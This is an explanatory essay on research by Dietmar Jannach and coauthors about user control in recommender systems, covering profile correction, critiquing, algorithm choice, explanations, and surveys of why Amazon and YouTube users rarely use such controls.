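# Dietmar Jannach and coauthors on user control in recommender systems

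## What is user control in a recommender system, and why did Jannach and his coauthors call for it?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for an individual user. The items might be products in an online shop, films on a streaming service or posts on a social network. User control is any way for users to deliberately influence their recommendations, such as a form for choosing favourite genres or a button that makes the system ignore an old purchase.

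Jannach, Naveed and Jugovac presented *User Control in Recommender Systems* at a conference on electronic commerce in Porto in September 2016. They classified the controls that other researchers had proposed and asked people what they thought of Amazon's. They started from the premise that recommenders guess what people like, mostly from past behaviour, and that people need a way to object when the guess is wrong.

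### How a recommender arrives at its list

A recommender system works from a user profile, its stored record of a user's actions and assumed preferences. Part of the profile may be explicit, such as a four-star rating for a film. The rest is implicit feedback, which the software infers from clicks, purchases, viewing time and other behaviour. Jugovac and Jannach (2017), in *Interacting with Recommenders*, point out that implicit signals often matter more than ratings in commercial practice. These signals require no effort from the user, but they are easy to misread, since a purchase does not show that the buyer liked the item.

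Each user has clicked on or rated only a small part of a large catalogue, so the software has to estimate how they would respond to the rest. The usual method is collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in the behaviour or ratings of many users. In its early form, the program estimates how much Anna would like a film she has not seen by finding the users whose past ratings most resemble hers and averaging their ratings of the film. More generally, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a model that assigns a score $s(u,i)$ to each pair of user $u$ and item $i$, and a basic strategy of showing each user the items with the highest scores. The user sees these items as a ranked list.

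Later methods used algebra instead of Anna's neighbours. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called latent factors. To get a score, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, if a user's factors are (0.9, −0.2) and a film's are (1.5, 0.4), the score is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.27. Training adjusts all the numbers until the scores match the known ratings as closely as possible. Nobody chooses what each number stands for, such as a taste for comedy, and it may not stand for anything a person could name.

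Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, therefore describe such models as black boxes for their users. Latent factors are uninterpreted weights, and a deep neural network has a large number of weights for nodes with "no obvious attached meaning". Researchers have interpreted some of the most important factors, so the models are not completely opaque. But user control is still difficult, because a factor model has no "likes action films" entry for Anna to delete. A neighbour-based system can at least show her the ratings behind a suggestion.

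Shops often attach a label instead, such as "Customers who bought … also bought", which gives some idea of the logic, or "Recommended for you", which gives none. A developer can also compute a justification separately, for instance by finding that buyers of one product often buy another and showing that rule beside an item the system picked by other means. Users may find the justification convincing, but correcting it wouldn't change the recommendations unless the developer also connected it to the model that picks the items.

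The problem persists in systems newer than the models of the 2010s. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a research roadmap for recommenders in which AI agents reason through several steps, notes that users often cannot tell how an agent reached its decision and have few ways to steer it.

### The argument for control

Jannach knew from his own work that a recommender could be built differently. His university page lists a chair at TU Dortmund from 2008 to 2017 and one at Klagenfurt since then. Before the Porto paper, he had helped develop Advisor Suite, a program that asked customers about their needs and applied explicit rules. It could show which rules had produced a suggestion, and customers who disagreed with a rule could change its weight. But experts had to write and update the rules, whereas collaborative filtering learns from data. Jugovac worked with Jannach in Dortmund. Naveed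 later built more open recommenders, including the interactive system that Naveed and Ziegler (2020) presented in *Featuristic*.

Jannach, Naveed and Jugovac argued in 2016 that a recommender system should let people state their preferences explicitly or give feedback on its recommendations. A recommender predicts relevance from a person's past preferences and observed behaviour, and its assumptions about that person can be incorrect or out of date. The 2019 chapter sets out the argument in more detail.

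Its main example is a gift. If someone buys a fishing rod for a brother, the software records an interest in fishing that the buyer does not have. Tastes also change. A viewer who once watched action films may have had enough of them, but the profile still counts every one. Neither mistake would matter much if the user could fix it, but the authors wrote that many systems offered no way to comment on a recommendation or correct the assumption behind it. Jugovac and Jannach had made the same complaint two years earlier, observing that in many applications users could only look through the recommendations.

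Ratings do not fully solve this problem. A user who dislikes the fishing tackle can give it one star, but according to Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, systems typically do not take such input into account immediately, the effect may be too small to notice, and some users do not know that their ratings count. In social news feeds, they suspect, many people do not even realise that software has selected the posts to suit their assumed preferences, which would leave them unable to object.

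The last step in the argument is that users who keep getting poor recommendations stop relying on them and, at worst, abandon the platform. People who get no explanation may also suspect that the list serves the seller's profit. This step is the least secure, because the chapter gives no figures for how many customers leave a shop over poor recommendations, and a shop can be worth visiting for other reasons. The weaker claim, that people learn to ignore suggestions that are usually wrong, is easier to believe and is enough to make bad profiles a problem for the provider too.

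Better inference might prevent some bad guesses. A system might learn to spot gifts from the wrapping option or the delivery address, for example, and spare the user the work of pointing them out. But it cannot infer a new wish from old behaviour. *Recommender Systems: Beyond Matrix Completion* (2016), by Jannach, Paul Resnick, Alexander Tuzhilin and Markus Zanker, gives the example of a restaurant recommender that already has data on a diner's tastes, location and time of day. One evening she wants to try a vegan restaurant, against all her past habits, and needs a way to tell the system. If she dislikes the meal, she also needs a way to stop it from suggesting vegan places from then on. The example does not show that every recommender needs elaborate controls.

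### Inspecting, correcting and steering

The gift buyer wants to correct a false entry in the profile. The diner wants to change tonight's recommendations, though her profile may be accurate. Other users only want to inspect their profile or the reasons for a recommendation, without changing anything.

Researchers in this area use the term "scrutability". In ordinary English, "scrutable" means capable of being deciphered, which covers only inspection. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, who study explanations in recommender systems, gave the term a stronger sense, which Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes follow, in which a scrutable system allows the user "to tell the system it is wrong". A screen that says "because you liked action films" explains a recommendation. The system is scrutable if the viewer can reply that this is no longer true and the system acts on the reply. *Audio Prototypical Network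 For Controllable Music Recommendation* (2025) keeps this sense, describing scrutable recommenders as ones that present the profile in a form people can understand and edit, with the edits directly influencing the recommendations.

User control is broader than access to one's profile. Someone who sees a suggested restaurant and asks for a cheaper one is exercising control, even if the system has never shown them a profile.

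### Beyond filling in a table

Why had researchers paid so little attention to any of this? Jannach, Resnick and colleagues trace the neglect to the way the field had come to define its problem. Put all users in the rows of a table and all items in the columns, enter the known ratings, and recommendation becomes a matter of predicting the empty cells. Computer scientists call this matrix completion. It is a well-defined problem, and it comes with a convenient test: hide some known ratings, predict them, and measure the error. The standard measure was the root mean squared error,

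$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat{r}_j - r_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{r}_j$ is the predicted rating, $r_j$ the true one and $n$ the number of hidden ratings.

Netflix, which has traced at least 75% of its downloads and rentals to recommendations, turned the test into a contest in 2006. It released 100 million customer ratings and offered a million dollars to the first team to beat its own system by 10% on this measure. More than 5,000 teams registered, and Netflix paid the prize in 2009. The contest did a great deal for matrix factorisation, but Jannach and his coauthors think it also helped to keep researchers on a narrow question.

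Some of their objections are statistical. People choose what to watch and what to rate, so the ratings a researcher can hide and then try to predict are a skewed sample of all possible ratings. In one study, people's ratings of songs assigned at random were distributed very differently from their ratings of songs they chose themselves. The error measure also weights a mistake about a film that will never appear in anyone's list as heavily as a mistake about the film at the top.

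Other objections concern the purpose of a recommendation. A system could predict every rating correctly and still make recommendations that aren't useful. A budget traveller may agree that a Michelin-starred restaurant deserves five stars and still be annoyed to see it suggested. Similarly, one Harry Potter film in a list makes the next one less useful.

Under the heading "Putting the user back in the loop", Jannach and his coauthors suggest that recommenders could ask questions, explain their recommendations, offer alternatives and adapt to the user's answers. They also propose redefining the task as finding the sequence of recommendations and conversational moves, such as requests for feedback, that best serves an overall goal over a chosen period. This differs from filling in the cells of a rating matrix because what the user tells the system becomes part of the problem. But the definition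 doesn't specify whose goal the system should serve. It may be the user's, the provider's or both, and the coauthors list revenue and loyalty beside user satisfaction. A system could therefore ask for the user's opinion and still put the provider's aims first.

### From the 2016 paper to the 2019 chapter

In 2017, Jugovac and Jannach widened the review to every kind of interaction between people and recommenders, searching ten years of computer science conferences along with journals. They cover the process from when a system asks for preferences to when the user reacts to the results, and treat user control as one topic among several, alongside list design, visualisation and persuasion. They found a fair number of inventive proposals, but they considered the amount of research on what happens after the list appears "vanishingly small" compared with the papers on predicting ratings and ranking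 items.

In a second review from the same year, *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2017) searched four databases for work on how advice-giving software explains its advice. They kept 217 of the 1,209 papers they found. In the 190 that proposed a technique or described a tool, they looked for sentences that revealed what the explanations were for. The most common purpose was transparency, meaning an account of how the system works. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes later reported that only seven works in the review dealt with scrutability, and they called this a major research gap. None of the user studies that Nunes and Jannach examined tested scrutability.

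The figure of seven shows that people who designed explanations very rarely aimed to let users tell the system it was wrong. It doesn't measure how many recommenders gave users some control. The review covers expert systems and decision support as well as recommenders, and the 2019 chapter cites a 1991 program for designing aluminium components as one example of scrutability. The search also required a word such as "explanation" or "justification", so it would tend to miss a paper about genre filters that explained nothing.

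That finding shaped the 2019 chapter, which Jannach and Jugovac wrote with Ingrid Nunes of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. Explanations, they argue, are a natural place to offer control, because a system that shows users its assumptions about them also shows them what to correct. An explanation is more useful for this when it identifies the particular input behind a suggestion, which the user can then reject, than when it describes the general method ("we recommend what similar users liked").

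### Whose reasons?

Throughout these texts, Jannach and his coauthors give practical reasons for user control: more relevant recommendations, greater trust, more satisfied users and wider acceptance of the system. In their taxonomy, Nunes and Jannach explicitly treat scrutability as a quality that users perceive and that contributes to stakeholders' goals, such as keeping people using the system. The 2019 chapter mentions fairness and European data protection law only briefly.

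Others have argued for user control from different premises. Harambam and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, define it as having direct effects on recommendations and place it within a "normative turn" in computer science towards fairness, accountability and ethics. They argue that it benefits society as well as the individual. *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (2025) listed AI safety among the fields it aimed to connect with research on recommenders that users can guide.

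Describing user control as human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, correct and override an automated system's decisions, also applies a term that Jannach and his coauthors did not choose. The phrase "human oversight" appears in neither the 2019 chapter nor the article on matrix completion. Nunes and Jannach come closest to the idea when they write, just after mentioning robots and self-driving cars, that many future advice-giving systems will need interfaces that let users give feedback on the advice or "overwrite a decision of the system".

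## In what ways can users correct and steer recommendations, and how did these fare in tests?

Jannach, Naveed and Jugovac sorted user controls by when people can use them. Three kinds apply during preference elicitation, when the system asks users what they want or like, and three apply once the recommendations are on screen. Jannach and colleagues kept this scheme in their 2019 chapter, where they also discuss the weaknesses of each kind.

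### Before the list appears

The simplest control is a form where users tick favourite genres or news topics, or rate their interest on a scale. In most cases the system can update the profile or filter the list at once. Netflix and Google News offered such forms. The fashion shop Topshop spread its questions over a quiz, which can collect more information without putting every option on one page. Forms are easy to understand, but the answers go out of date, because most people will probably not update them when their tastes change. Everyone also gets the same questions, however unusual their needs.

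A conversational recommender chooses its next question based on earlier answers. It might talk to a novice through an avatar and give an expert a detailed form. Advisor Suite, a rule-based program that Jannach helped develop, worked this way, and it suggested workarounds when no product met all of a customer's requirements. It is hard to persuade people to go through several questions even once. These systems also depend on rules written by experts, and they usually serve a single purchase without building a long-term profile. Jannach and colleagues had hand-built dialogues in mind, since language models had not yet made it practical to take requests in plain words.

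In critiquing, the system shows an example, such as a restaurant, and the user replies "cheaper" or "closer to my location". The system then finds a better match, and they repeat this until the user is satisfied. Every reply has a visible effect, but reaching a good restaurant can take many rounds. Compound critiques, such as "cheaper and closer", can shorten the process but require more mental effort from the user. The user states a preference and reacts to a recommendation in the same step, so critiquing belongs on both sides of the scheme, as Jannach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

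### Once the list is on screen

Users can adjust the list of recommendations by sorting it, filtering out a genre or deleting an item. Facebook, for example, let people keep posts from favourite users at the top of their feeds. Such tools are easy to build. More ambitious systems show a graph that links each recommendation to the ratings or friends behind it. The user can then change a rating or give a friend less weight, and the system recalculates the list. This approach assumes that people will spend time on the task and understand how other users affect their recommendations. Jugovac and Jannach also doubt that it would work on large sites, where similar users are numerous and anonymous and the system may be unable to recalculate in real time.

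Users can also control the recommendation strategy, either by picking an algorithm or by setting how much each of several algorithms counts. In 2014, Denis Parra and colleagues built a system with sliders for simple strategies such as "Most bookmarked" and "Similar to your favorites", and a diagram that showed which strategy had produced each item. Controlling the strategy in principle gives users the most control, but it is also the most likely to overwhelm them, so it has stayed mainly in research. The labels matter a great deal, because "Most bookmarked" is easy to understand, whereas Jugovac and Jannach think a slider for matrix factorisation would probably be of little help.

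Interactive explanations let users correct the stated reason for a recommendation. Shopr, a mobile shopping recommender that Béatrice Lamche and colleagues presented in 2014, gave reasons such as "because you currently like blue". A user who disagreed could tap the word "blue" and select other colours, which immediately refined the recommendations. Amazon's explanation feature is a simpler commercial version. Changes to the rule weights in Advisor Suite also took effect at once, but according to Jannach and colleagues, nobody had systematically evaluated how useful the adjustable weights were. Jugovac and Jannach identify two open problems, which are keeping such explanations intuitive and updating the list immediately when a complex machine-learning model produces it.

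### Rejecting a cot or removing a pram

An invented example shows why it matters where the correction goes. A shop's profile of a customer contains two novels, A and B, and a pram bought as a gift. The shop scores each new item by adding up its similarities to these three items.

| Candidate | Similarity to novel A | Similarity to novel B | Similarity to pram | Score | Score without the pram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
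| Novel C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cot | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Baby monitor | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The cot ranks first. If the customer rejects it and the shop only deletes it from the list, the baby monitor takes its place, because the pram is still in the profile. The customer would then have to reject the monitor and any other baby product that scored above 0.9. But if the shop explains that it suggested the cot "because you bought a pram" and lets the customer remove the pram from the profile, novel C moves to the top in one step.

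A filter against baby products would also put novel C first, but only while it stayed on. A slider that halved the pram's weight would lower the cot's score to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 and the monitor's to 0.475. Novel C would then rank first, and the baby products would stay further down the list, where a customer who still had some use for them could find them.

The effect of each correction is easy to work out here because every score is a sum over items the customer recognises. Matrix factorisation would give the customer no such table, because it computes scores from latent factors.

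### Lists that people tuned themselves

*TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) gave people sliders of this kind for music. The program starts from the bands a person has liked on Facebook and looks for new ones through related Wikipedia articles, Facebook friends with similar tastes, and Twitter users whom an online directory lists as experts. The screen shows the liked bands on the left, these sources in the middle and the recommendations on the right, connected by lines. When a user drags the slider for Pink Floyd upwards, the screen immediately shows the Wikipedia category "English Rock Music Groups" gaining weight, along with the Beatles and Radiohead.

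Thirty-two participants, most of them students, adjusted the sliders in three versions of the interface and then rated 15 recommendations from each of nine methods, six automatic and three interactive. Bostandjiev and colleagues turned the ratings into a utility score that gives the most weight to the top of each list. The full interface averaged 7.54, against about 6.0 for the best automatic method, and the difference was statistically significant.

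This result supports user control, but Bostandjiev and colleagues themselves call it "clearly not a fair comparison". Participants using the full interface could see the recommendations change as they moved the sliders, so they could keep adjusting until they liked the list they would later rate. The two restricted versions, which hid the recommendations during tuning, are a fairer test. The interactive methods did better on average than the automatic ones, but the paper reports no significant advantage for either restricted version. The main significance test may also have included fewer than the 32 participants, since its degrees of freedom (3.72 and 52.11) correspond to 15, perhaps because many sets of ratings were incomplete.

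In a questionnaire, participants also tended to agree that the interface helped them understand where their recommendations came from and that interacting with it improved those recommendations. Everyone who filled it in had used the sliders, so the questionnaire doesn't support Jugovac and Jannach's description of the study as showing higher satisfaction than with a non-interactive system. The ratings do allow a comparison between interactive and automatic methods, but they measure how much people liked the recommended bands, not how satisfied they were with the system.

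An experiment by Yoshinori Hijikata and colleagues, also from 2012, had a related problem. Jugovac and Jannach report that it remained unclear whether people with controls were more satisfied because they had the controls or because their recommendations had become more accurate. The difference matters to designers because, if accuracy was the reason, better automatic recommendations could satisfy users just as well without controls.

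In 2015, F. Maxwell Harper and colleagues tried a much simpler control on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. Users started with a list of recommended films and adjusted it for qualities such as popularity and recency until they were satisfied. In a survey at the end, they judged the adjusted list better than the original. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group behind MovieLens, reports in its summary of *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* that users found the adjusted list more helpful for choosing a film and closer to their preferences.

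The survey has the same weakness as the TasteWeights ratings, because people were judging lists they had just adjusted to their own liking. How they set the popularity knob is more informative. Most wanted more popular films, which suggests that the default was too obscure, and MovieLens could have corrected that without giving users any control. But no single default would have suited everyone, because a minority wanted even more obscure films, and some users kept their lists much as they were while others replaced their top recommendations completely.

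### Choosing an algorithm on MovieLens

These studies asked people to use a control and then asked what they thought of the result. Another MovieLens experiment recorded whether users chose to use a control at all. In the 2019 chapter, Jannach and colleagues describe the control, a widget for switching between four algorithms, but cite Harper's paper for it. The experiment comes from Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues' *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), as Jugovac and Jannach had correctly stated in 2017. Harper also coauthored Ekstrand's paper, which may explain the mistake.

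Ekstrand and colleagues used the launch of a new version of the site. They assigned each returning user at random to one of three algorithms, and a short notice pointed out that users could change it from a menu at the top of the page. The menu hid the technical names behind characters from role-playing games:

- The Peasant, described as "non-personalized", relied on average ratings.
- The Bard used the groups of films a user had said they liked. Nobody started with it, but anyone could select it.
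- The Warrior recommended films similar to those the user had rated highly.
- The Wizard used matrix factorisation. Its description, "based on ratings", was the same as the Warrior's.

Over almost five months, 748 of the 3,005 users (24.9%) switched algorithms at least once, and 539 of them ended up with a different one from the one they started with. Switchers made a median of three changes, and 63% made all of theirs in a single session. The Wizard was the most common final choice, followed fairly closely by the Warrior.

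This is the best evidence in the group that people will use a control, because it comes from logs of what they did on a working website. Even so, three quarters of the users never changed the setting, although the users studied were committed members with a median account age of about four and a half years. On a shopping site, the share who change it might well be lower. The study did not measure satisfaction. Among users whom Ekstrand and colleagues could follow for at least a month, 83.4% of switchers signed in again a week or more after entering the experiment, compared with 54.5% of the others. But keen users are probably more likely both to explore the menu and to come back, and the researchers warn against treating the difference as an effect of switching.

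They also tried to predict which algorithm each person would settle on from the age of the account, the number and variety of films the person had rated, and the properties of the lists each algorithm produced. None of these predicted the choice better than the algorithms' general popularity did. MovieLens therefore had no reliable way to choose for a user, which is a better argument for offering the control than the sign-in figures are.

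The Wizard tended to recommend less popular films than its rivals, yet most of Harper's participants on the same site asked for more popular ones. These results are compatible because algorithms differ in many ways at once. The Wizard also predicted ratings most accurately, so people may have chosen it for its accuracy and put up with the less popular films. A popularity knob changes only one thing and is labelled accordingly, so turning it expresses a much more specific preference than picking the Wizard does.

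### Explanation and control together

Naveed and Ziegler built the prototype Featuristic because explanations usually do not connect a recommended item with the features a user prefers. It combines collaborative filtering with data about the items, explains its suggestions in terms of both, and lets users change their preferences. In a user study, they compared it with a conventional filtering system whose explanations were simple and fixed. Because Featuristic had both richer explanations and more controls, this comparison cannot show how much the controls contributed.

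In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "information asymmetry", where users cannot see how a system produces its recommendations, from "power asymmetry", where users cannot influence them. An explanation addresses only the first. Their design, styled after TikTok, is meant to address both. Users adjust sliders to set how much the system should rely on each of five kinds of data, including demographics, search history and what friends do. They can also choose whether it favours recent or long-term behaviour. A coloured icon beside each video shows which kind of data contributed most, so a user who turns up the slider for clicks and viewing time should soon see more of its green icons.

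Wu and colleagues walked 19 people through the design and interviewed them. Participants wanted an active influence over personalisation, and the features helped them understand how their actions affected the results. But the design was a mock-up built to provoke discussion, with no working recommender behind it. The interviews are therefore evidence of what people want from such controls, but not of whether anyone would keep adjusting five sliders in daily use or whether the recommended videos would improve.

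### Profile, algorithm or list?

If a platform adds only one kind of control, where should it go? Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control*, tested this with 184 people whom they recruited online. The participants used CourseMapper, a learning platform that recommends videos to help with concepts a learner has marked as not understood. Ain and colleagues assigned 46 people to each of four versions:

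- The basic version let learners mark concepts and get recommendations, with no further controls.
- The input version also let them select concepts and set the weight of each one.
- The process version added a choice of four algorithms and sliders for ranking factors, such as a video's views or likes.
- The output version let them sort the list, save videos and say whether a video had helped.

Everyone then filled in the same questionnaire. On a five-point scale, perceived control averaged 3.51 with input controls, 3.35 with process controls, 3.13 in the basic version and 2.96 with output controls. Only the difference between input and output controls was statistically significant. There were no significant differences in satisfaction, which ranged from 3.56 to 3.81, or in trust, transparency or the perceived quality of the recommendations.

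These results give little support to the idea that extra controls make people happier. None of the three additions significantly increased learners' feeling of control or their satisfaction compared with the basic version. However, the basic version already let learners tell the system what they hadn't understood, so the experiment compared some control with more. A recommender that guessed from clicks alone might have done much worse. With 46 people in each group, the study could also have missed small effects. Ain and colleagues conclude that control improves trust and satisfaction, but the four versions did not differ on either, so their conclusion has to rest on how the questionnaire answers relate to one another and on participants' comments.

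The low score for output controls makes sense given the pram example. Sorting or saving videos doesn't change which ones the system selects, and a "helpful" click could at best improve later recommendations, which matter little in a half-hour study. When Ain and colleagues asked whether people wanted more control, 21 of the 46 in the output group said yes, and 13 of them wanted more control over the input.

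By contrast, Ain and colleagues cite a 2018 study of music recommendation by Yucheng Jin and coauthors in which control over the output was the most favourable single option. The two results do not directly conflict, because Jin's study looked at mental effort and whether people accepted the recommendations. Control over the list may be the easiest to use and still leave people feeling that the important decisions are made elsewhere.

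In a 2017 study, Jin and coauthors found that a high level of control produced the best recommendations but took more mental effort, and most participants preferred a low or medium level. Among CourseMapper users with process controls, half wanted more options, mainly ways to filter out unwanted videos and give feedback. The other half had enough options, and some of them thought that more controls would only complicate things.

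## Why did so few Amazon customers use a control they found useful?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave people a control and asked them to try it. Amazon's customers had to find the site's control themselves and decide it was worth using. Jannach, Naveed and Jugovac surveyed customers to find out how many had done so.

### The option behind "Because you purchased"

In 2016, Amazon often explained a recommendation by naming one or more products the customer had recently viewed, bought or put on a wish list, with a label such as "Because you purchased ...". Jugovac and Jannach note that Amazon also used these explanations to ask for feedback. Customers could rate the recommended product or the earlier one, say they already owned the recommended one, or say they were not interested in it. They could also choose "Don't use for recommendation", which told Amazon to stop basing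 suggestions on the earlier product.

The buyer of the pram needs that last option, but it worked on only one product at a time. Amazon's customers had no way to reject a whole category at once, whereas a user of the shopping app Shopr who rejected a pair of shoes could then say that shoes in general did not interest them.

### Most people had not found the page

In the first phase of the survey, participants looked at a screenshot of the feature and answered 15 questions about it. More than 90% said they knew they could influence their recommendations in some way. Only 20% knew the page where Amazon kept the explanations and feedback options, and about 8% had ever used the feature. About 75% said the meaning of "Don't use for recommendation" was very clear or that they could guess it. On average, participants thought the feature was useful, but their intention to use it was rather low.

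Jannach and colleagues concluded from the 75% that a lack of understanding did not explain why people avoided the feature, and they looked for other reasons in the second phase. But a simpler explanation, already present in the first phase, is that four in five participants did not know where the control was. If everyone who had used it was among the 20% who knew the page, then 40% of that group (8 ÷ 20) had used the control. That is a fairly high share for a setting that many customers would need only after buying a gift.

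*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States about four buttons. The table compares its estimates with the Amazon figures, though the comparison is rough.

| Control | Knew about it | Had used it, among those who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: feedback on explanations | 20% | about 40% |
| YouTube: delete a video from the watch history | 51% | 54% |
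| YouTube: "Not interested" | 56% | 83% |
| YouTube: "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% |
| YouTube: "Dislike" | 94% | 38% |

The questions in the two surveys differed slightly. The YouTube usage figures cover only people who had also received unwanted recommendations, and the question gave offensive or triggering videos as examples. Such videos are a stronger reason to act than a recommendation for an irrelevant product, such as a fishing rod. Still, deleting a video from the history is the closest match to excluding a purchase, since both change the profile, and the larger difference between these two controls is in how many people knew about them. On MovieLens, a notice told returning users about the algorithm menu, and a quarter of them switched algorithms at least once.

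Almost everyone knew the "Dislike" button, but relatively few had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations, so a lack of awareness doesn't fully explain why people leave controls unused. Perhaps they read the button's name as a judgment of one video more than an instruction to the recommender.

All the figures in the table rely on people's memory of what they had done. The 2019 chapter also gives its percentages without sample sizes, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 8%. Logs would be better evidence if they showed how many people used each control. *Beyond Centralization* (2026), which describes a recommender with user-operated settings, reports 248 settings changes and at least 79 "don't recommend" actions by its participants. The controls therefore got some use, but a few enthusiasts could account for much of it. Amazon must have the relevant logs for its own site,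 but it gave no figure for how many people use such controls when it introduced About You, a single page where customers can view, edit or remove the preferences behind their recommendations.

### Four reasons to leave it alone

In the second phase, Jannach and his coauthors showed the same screenshot to a different group and asked mainly why they would or would not use the feature, letting them answer partly in their own words. About a third were not interested in recommendations in general. About a quarter thought using the feature would take too much effort, and another quarter feared bad consequences, such as irreversible changes to their profile. Privacy concerns put off 19%.

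These are reasons for not using a feature the researchers had just pointed out, so they help explain the low intention to use it, but not why most of the first group had never come across the page. Because the groups were different, the survey can't show whether the people who called the feature useful also found it too much trouble. There may not be much of a contradiction anyway, since someone who never buys gifts on Amazon can sincerely call the option useful and have no plans to use it.

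The largest group, people who ignore recommendations, is also the hardest for a designer to help. They gain nothing from better recommendations, and an easier button won't change that. The only control likely to appeal to them is one that hides recommendations altogether. However, some of them may have lost interest because the recommendations were poor, which Jannach and colleagues expect to happen when users can't correct a profile. The survey did not follow anyone over time, so it can't distinguish these people from those who never cared.

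The effort of using the control is easier to reduce. A customer had to notice a bad suggestion, trace it to an old purchase and exclude that purchase, then do the same for the next bad suggestion. Jugovac and Jannach describe a similar problem with ratings, where users make the effort immediately but get better recommendations only later. One way to reduce the effort is to put the control where people are already looking. Instagram is testing shortcuts in the feed to its "Your Algorithm" settings, as Mangalam (2026) reports in *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*.

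The fear of bad consequences is more surprising, since the worst likely outcome is a few odd suggestions. Jugovac and Jannach cite an older study with a similar finding, in which a question such as "What is your favorite movie?" could make people overly careful because they feared the effects of a poor answer. People seem to expect a single statement to affect their recommendations a great deal, and they have no reason to worry less if the shop doesn't tell them how much it counts.

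### Privacy and the wrong kind of control

The chapter does not specify what the 19% were worried about. They may have worried that correcting a profile would give the shop new information. For example, excluding the pram suggests that the customer didn't buy it for their own baby.

In *Privacy Concerns in Online Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Wang and Jin (2014) tested whether more control would make people worry less, using 385 Amazon customers in the United States. Participants imagined that they had bought 26 kinds of product, from furniture to HIV tests, and rated from 1 to 7 how concerned they would be if Amazon used this information for recommendations. Some, chosen at random, read that they could control how much access Amazon had to their demographic details and purchase history. The researchers also varied whether the product information came from purchases or from the customer's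 own ratings.

For ordinary products, control lowered average concern about purchase history from 2.40 to 1.91 but left concern about ratings unchanged at 2.13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who rate a product have already chosen to reveal their opinion, so further control adds little. For sensitive products, control reduced concern from 3.97 to 3.49, with no significant difference between purchases and ratings. The paper's main finding, that control reduces concern about purchase history but not ratings, therefore holds only for ordinary products.

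Control had no effect on trust in Amazon. But it made people think the benefits of disclosing information were more worth the risk, and this accounted for part of the fall in concern.

Despite these results, "Don't use for recommendation" might not reassure the 19%. Zhang and colleagues told people that they could limit what Amazon accessed. With the 2016 option, customers could only tell Amazon to disregard a purchase when choosing what to recommend. As Jannach and colleagues describe it, the option did not remove the purchase from Amazon's records, so a customer who dislikes being tracked has little reason to use it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their participants only imagined the purchases and the control, and might have reacted differently to a real interface.

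### Would the proposed remedies work?

Jannach and colleagues suggest an undo function, the remedy that best fits the reason people gave. Amazon now offers something similar. Its help page *Improve Your Recommendations* describes a switch labelled "Use this item for recommendations" beside each past purchase, and customers can also restore a product they once marked "Not interested". On Amazon's video service, pressing the thumbs-down button a second time cancels the first press, according to *Personalize Your Prime Video Recommendations*. A switch is a good choice because people can see that it is reversible before they use it. An undo command that appears only afterwards would not help someone who was too worried to click in the first place. Even a perfect undo function would help only the quarter who feared bad consequences, and some of them might then find the feature too much effort.

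The second remedy is to communicate the effects and benefits of controls more clearly. This seems at odds with the conclusion that understanding wasn't the problem. Most participants understood the label, or thought they could guess its meaning, but a quarter of the second group were afraid of what would happen if they used the control. People can understand an instruction without knowing what will happen if they follow it, and the survey's question about clarity seems to have covered only the instruction.

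Showing customers what a control does may work better than describing it. A participant in *Beyond Centralization* said that turning on learning from their history had made the recommendations' behaviour clearer. On Amazon, by contrast, customers may need to refresh a page before their changes appear, according to its help page. A clearer description could also do harm if the control doesn't work as described. In the 2012 experiment by Hijikata and colleagues, people given feedback controls that secretly had no effect were even less satisfied than those who had no controls.

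Incentives are a weaker idea. Jannach and colleagues want providers to convince people that better recommendations are worth the effort, which is reasonable but won't persuade the third who don't care about recommendations. One participant in the interviews by Wu and colleagues proposed points or rewards for using the controls. Those would probably increase clicks, but they would also give people a reason to move a slider that is already in the right place, which could make their profiles worse.

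The last proposal is to fit controls to the user's expertise, for instance by leaving out technical details for non-experts. Seven of Wu and colleagues' participants independently wanted something similar, a basic version with "advanced settings" for those who want more. This makes sense for a design with five sliders, but would help little with Amazon's feature, which was already simple. Having the system estimate how expert each user is also adds one more assumption that may be wrong. Letting people open the advanced settings themselves avoids this problem.

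Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) write in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems (Extended Abstract)*, a one-page summary of the chapter, that the literature and the survey indicate that suitable interface metaphors and low cognitive complexity are crucial for people to accept such controls. The survey only weakly supports this, because its respondents rejected a simple control with a mostly clear label, largely for reasons unrelated to complexity.

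### People who cannot say what they want

All these remedies assume that users know what they want to change. Xie and Qi (2026) argue in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* that many do not, and that controls are useless to people who "do not know which knob to turn". They interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 found their feeds repetitive, and nine had wanted something different but could not say what. Three had tried marking posts "not interested", and one of them complained of then getting more of the same category.

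Xie and Qi, who list Xiaohongshu email addresses, built a prototype called RED-REC that initiates the interaction with the user. After the user scrolls past about 20 posts, a button appears. Tapping it shows an observation about the feed, such as "75% is food and fashion", and three or four replies to choose from, including "Surprise me with something completely new". The user gets at most one further question, and then the system replaces 20–30% of the posts at each refresh.

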